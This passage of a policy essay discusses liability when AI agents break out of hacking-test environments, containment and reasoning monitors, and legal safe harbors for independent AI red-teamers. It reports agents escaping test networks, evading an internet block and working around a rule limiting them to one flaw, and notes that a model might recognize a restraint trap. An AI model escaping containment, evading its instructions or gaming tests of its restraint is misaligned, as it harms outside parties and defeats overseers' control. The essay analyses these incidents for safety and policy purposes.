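The main US anti-hacking law suits these cases poorly because it is aimed mostly at people who intend to break in. An ordinary negligence claim looks more promising. The victim would have to show that the developer, the testing firm or both failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the damage. In the US, a client usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, though there are exceptions for unusually dangerous work, and a client is always liable for its own carelessness.

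Anthropic would struggle to argue that it was only a client. It supplied the model and ran it without the usual safeguards, and its instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic has also said that both companies could have checked the connections and read the logs more thoroughly. Irregular ran the environment and chose a fictional company name that matched a real company's. A court could reasonably find both companies at fault.

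A claim against OpenAI would probably be stronger on whether the company took enough care. Negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI's staff had twice found agents breaking out of bounds in the two weeks before the attack. Any developer that runs a similar test now has this episode as a warning. Victims would still have difficulty recovering damages, since many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

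The developer and the testing firm can agree by contract how to split the damages from an accident, but their contract doesn't take away the rights of a victim who never signed it. The split still matters because it affects how careful each of them is. Suppose a $300,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a small testing firm that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million would save only $100,000 in expected losses, so it would do better financially to skip the precaution. If the victim could also collect from the developer, the developer would have a reason to insist on the precaution. Compulsory insurance would help for a similar reason, if the insurer inspected the test environment.

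Lawmakers could go further and make developers pay for any break-in during a test, even if they weren't careless. This would protect victims best, but a rule that covered only tests would discourage testing. It would also miss ordinary training, where some of OpenAI's early warning signs appeared. In May, for instance, an agent with a spreadsheet task tried to get around a block on internet access. A better rule would make developers liable for any harm their models do to outsiders while the models are under their control, so that skipping a test wouldn't reduce their liability.

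### Less testing, better containment or different testers

Testing less in response to these incidents wouldn't remove a model's dangerous abilities. The company would go on training and using the model, and would choose its defences with even less idea of what they had to withstand. A government review before release wouldn't have caught the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the company was never going to release it.

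OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, far more than it needed for a rough score. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, trying each of the 898 tasks once would give a score with a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points. Ten attempts per task would narrow the margin to about one point, but that extra precision is rarely worth having ten times as many agents to watch. OpenAI needed more runs because it was comparing several models and budgets, but it didn't have to run so many at once.

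Removing impossible tasks would help too. Writing a working exploit for every flaw, as *BountyBench* did, would show which tasks are possible, but it would take a lot of expert time. Deleting every task that no model has solved would be quicker, but it would also remove the hardest solvable tasks, which are the most useful for measuring the next model.

Writing clearer instructions is easier still. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had said which systems were off limits. OpenAI found in early experiments that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and standing instructions of its products. But OpenAI doesn't say how much this lowers the capability score, and a real attacker wouldn't include such instructions. The ExploitGym agents had also been told to use only the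 specified flaw, and hundreds of them worked hard to get around that rule.

The remaining option is stronger containment. OpenAI now requires several independent barriers around high-risk tests, and automatic monitors that read the agents' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI developed the monitoring after it knew what to look for. The 30-minute deadline may matter more, because in June people chose to continue even though the alert had worked.

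No barrier is certain to hold. OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, after it had begun these changes. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter test environments and monitoring help, but that it is hard for people to build a secure box for something much smarter than they are.

Testers could therefore check a model's restraint before they measure its ability. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution to see whether the model goes out of bounds. A model that fails should get a smaller budget and a more isolated network before testers run it on hundreds of hard tasks. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because a model might recognize the trap.

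Outsourcing the tests wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Anthropic's incidents happened in a specialist firm's environment, and AISI's at a government institute. An outside tester brings fresh judgement, but each side can then assume that the other has checked the connections. Developers and testers could reduce that risk by having one named person confirm before every test that the network is closed, and by allowing either side to stop the run.

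Outsiders have a clearer advantage after an accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish how an agent's misbehaviour arose and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its people had six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded questions about training. If developers had to agree to a full investigation before running tests of this kind, they couldn't narrow its scope once they knew what it might find.

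## Legal protection for independent testers

The investigators METR has in mind would enter a company with its permission. An independent researcher usually has only a customer's account, and its terms may forbid the behaviour she wants to test. The company can close her account or sue her, and a prosecutor could in principle charge her with a crime.

### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely penalty is a ban. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how often this happened or whether the companies had good reasons. In the case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and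 Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

A ban without a refund can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, but losing access can cost far more, because many researchers need the same account for other work. Most hacking tests pay nothing, yet if a ban would cost a researcher $20,000 and a test carries a 10% risk of one, the test has an expected cost of $2,000 on top of what she spends running it.

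Other researchers told Longpre and colleagues that uncertainty leads them to study milder attacks instead of the most dangerous ones. Much of the work also focuses on models such as Meta's Llama, which researchers can download and run without an account. As a result, outsiders learn most about the hacking ability of models that trail the frontier. The evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do this research, so it leaves out anyone the risks had already deterred.

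The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is one of two American laws that create most of the legal risk for testers. It covers people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have, and it allows both lawsuits and prosecutions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by using their access for a forbidden purpose, but it left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. A tester who only breaks the terms of service therefore has a reasonable defence, though it is probably weaker if she returns under a new account after a ban.

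The other law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

No AI company seems to have sued a good-faith tester under either law. But OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking when it tried to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed, as some of the same researchers note in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI was defending itself in a commercial dispute, so the accusation is weak evidence that it would sue a researcher, but it does show how a company might describe unwelcome prompting in court.

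### How software researchers won protection

People who look for ordinary software flaws have faced similar threats. In 2021, Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had pointed out a security flaw in a state website. Researchers and their allies spent years winning the protections that now exist.

Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and how they should report a flaw. These policies often include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith. GitHub, for instance, promises not to sue, press for prosecution or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It can't stop another company from suing, so it shares details of a report with an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action.

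Security researchers won an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety.

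How much this helps someone testing an AI company depends on what she tests. If she tests the company's servers for flaws, she is doing ordinary security research. If she looks for a jailbreak, she can argue that a hole in a model's safeguards is a security flaw, but a prosecutor might disagree. A capability evaluation is the hardest to classify as security research, because a researcher measuring how well a model writes exploits isn't looking for a flaw in the computer she is accessing.

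CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI developers and found that their safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. They proposed that companies voluntarily offer people who test released models a legal safe harbor, which would protect them from lawsuits by the company, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect their accounts. Both would cover research into any model behaviour, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids.

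Under the legal safe harbor, the company would:

- not threaten or sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy
- treat their work as authorized under the CFAA and make no DMCA claim over it
- waive any terms of service that would forbid the research
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else takes legal action.

Under the technical safe harbor, an AI developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would not restrict research because it conflicted with the developer's interests. The developer would also offer independent review of applications for access, a transparent process for appealing suspensions, and reinstatement for researchers it had wrongly penalized.

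Researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting services or harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

The legal promise would cover only civil claims, since a company can't grant immunity from prosecution. It might still help in a criminal case, because it is hard to prove that access was unauthorized when the computer's owner said in advance that it was allowed.

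A central feature of the proposal is that somebody judges researchers' good faith after the testing, by what they did. A company that decides beforehand whom to trust may choose people it knows. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its access programmes. Judging good faith afterwards can protect students and hobbyists who have no connections. Whoever judges can also consider evidence that didn't exist when the researcher typed the request, such as which machine the researcher attacked and whether they reported what they found.

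The drawback of the legal safe harbor is that testers have to do the work before they know for certain that they qualify, so it matters who decides. Longpre and colleagues think the safe harbor's most important condition is that the company does not have sole discretion over this decision. With sole discretion, a company would be judging the good faith of someone who may just have embarrassed it. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that discretion at the time.

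Testers' accounts are harder to protect by judging their conduct afterwards alone, because a company acts on what its monitoring finds within seconds or days. The proposal therefore offers two options. A university or other trusted body could approve researchers beforehand and give them access through its own account keys, for which it would be responsible. Otherwise, the company could ban testers first and then hear their appeals, ideally with an independent reviewer.

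### What has changed since

Before the proposal was public, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". By July 2024, OpenAI was promising legal protection on its bounty page for research on model issues that complied with the company's policy, though it paid no reward for most of this research. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope of the protection ambiguous.

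In the Copyright Office's 2024 review of exemptions from Section 1201, researchers asked for one that would cover testing the trustworthiness of AI. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the office, refused. This was partly because, as Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra explain for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office concluded that three common techniques don't violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

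A researcher facing a DMCA threat over one of these could now cite the office's view. But a court might disagree, and the view doesn't cover techniques such as breaking encryption. It also has no effect on the CFAA. The next review is due in 2027.

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, written by six of the original paper's authors, presented the proposal to policymakers. It reported that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it. The brief relies on the 2024 review of company policies, so it isn't separate evidence that protections hadn't improved since then.

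In January 2026, HackerOne turned part of the idea into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers whom third parties pursue (HackerOne, 2026). These commitments cover only AI systems that the organization owns or controls and, under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, only research that the tester reports to the organization while its programme is active.

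Like Longpre and colleagues, HackerOne says in its guidance that an organization shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith. It adds that the organization can't withdraw protection retroactively. But the launch announcement doesn't include a commitment to reinstate banned accounts. Companies must also opt in to the new text protecting AI testers, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for software research by default in every new programme.

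No frontier AI company appears to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor by late 2026. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and the safe harbor entry is blank in its record of Anthropic's bug bounty from May 2026. Anthropic makes its own promise not to sue, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. Its bounty programme also excludes jailbreaks, which it asks people to report by email.

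A safe harbor badge doesn't guarantee that a programme's policy contains the matching terms, so researchers need to read the policy itself. HackerOne listed the disclosure programme that Anthropic closed in May as having the older safe harbor, although Anthropic's policy gave the company the same sole discretion that HackerOne advises against. Anthropic's later invitation to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 implies permission to look for them, but not necessarily to measure how well the model hacks.

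Other companies have less formal arrangements. In 2024 Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks on its service but did not explicitly promise testers legal protection. xAI provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks and directs reports of software flaws to its bounty programme. A reporting channel is useful, but having one doesn't give testers legal protection.

### Why a hacking test looks like an attack

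Someone who measures a model's hacking ability has to ask it for exploits, often dozens in a row, and may reword a request when the model refuses. Account monitoring meant to catch criminals should detect this pattern, whereas few people would mistake a bias researcher's questions for a crime.

New state laws may make companies less willing to assume that independent testers are acting in good faith. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, examined ten state bills on frontier AI, four of which had become law. None of the bills regulates researchers, and none contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a model.

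The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, with thresholds too high for any ordinary test to reach. Michigan's, for example, are more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But developers have to control the abilities that might lead to such a disaster before one happens, and security researchers use those same abilities. Disclose.io calls this effect on researchers an inference, and AI companies were already refusing hacking requests before any of the bills existed.

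Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention permission. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds what the owner granted, so an authorized test doesn't count. Connecticut's wording, the best of the ten, keeps authorized tests out of the risks a developer must plan for, but it doesn't stop the developer from banning the tester.

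### One banned researcher

Suppose a researcher who has no agreement with an AI company wants to know how well its public model writes exploits. She installs old versions of ten open-source programs on her own machine, which she has disconnected from every network. She asks the model for an exploit for each program's known flaw and copies the code across by hand. After the fourth request, the company bans her.

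She has not attacked anyone else's computer, so only her use of the model could be called unauthorized access. She has lost her account, the rest of her test and perhaps other projects. The table shows what each protection would change.

| Protection | Legal risk | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor for the company's software | Little change, since she wasn't testing that software | No change |
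| Justice Department policy | Prosecution less likely, if her work counts as security research | No change |
| Copyright Office's view | Weaker DMCA claim if she used jailbreaks or opens a new account | No change, and the company can ban the new account too |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | No lawsuit from the company, if she reports her research to it | An argument that the ban was wrong, but no promised reinstatement |
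| Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbor | No lawsuit from the company, which can't decide alone that she acted in bad faith | No change |
| Technical safe harbor, with an appeal | No change | Reasons for the ban, a review and reinstatement if she acted in good faith |
| Technical safe harbor, with approval beforehand | No change | Probably no ban |

Most of these protections cover a lawsuit, which was never very likely. The technical safe harbor addresses the tester's actual problem, losing her account, but it is the protection companies have done least to adopt. An appeal would also have to be quick, because if it took two months, the company might have replaced the model by the time she got her account back.

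At a hearing, a tester could show her list of targets, her records and her isolated machine. Her claim to have been testing would be more credible if she had written down her plan and sent it to a colleague before she began, because a malicious hacker could make the same claim afterwards.

If the tester won, she would regain access only to the public version of the model, with its refusals still in place. To measure the model's full ability, she would still need verified access or an agreement with the company.

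### Would protection shelter attackers?

An AI company can object that criminals would claim to be researchers. Attackers have already fooled a model with that claim, and a company that hesitated to ban them would give them more time to do damage. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on obeying the law and following a strict disclosure policy. Someone who stole data would not qualify, so the company could still sue or ban them.

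The reply is convincing for the legal safe harbor. A thief who uses a model to break into a hospital already risks prison, so a promise not to sue honest testers is unlikely to affect his decision, and he couldn't claim its protection anyway. The reply is less convincing for accounts, because wrongly restoring one lets an attacker keep using the model. That mistake is also more dangerous now than when the proposal was published in March 2024, because models have become much better at hacking.

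The number of attackers who regain access through appeals depends mostly on how many of them appeal. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for hacking requests, 20 of which belong to researchers. Its reviewers restore 90% of the researchers who appeal and, by mistake, 2% of the attackers. If everybody appealed, 18 researchers and about 20 attackers would get their accounts back. If the company required proof of identity and evidence of the work, and only 5% of attackers then appealed, about one attacker would succeed. These figures are invented, but they suggest that companies should require more than a plausible story.

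A company could also keep blocking dangerous requests without banning everyone who makes them. Longpre and colleagues want to shield researchers from moderation as well as suspension, but an exemption from moderation is hard to justify for a model that can take over a company network. For hacking tests, the company could promise not to sue, keep its filters on, suspend an account while it investigates, and let an outsider hear the appeal within a week or two. An attacker would gain little from this, and the researcher with ten old programs would know before she started that she wouldn't lose her account over four refused requests.
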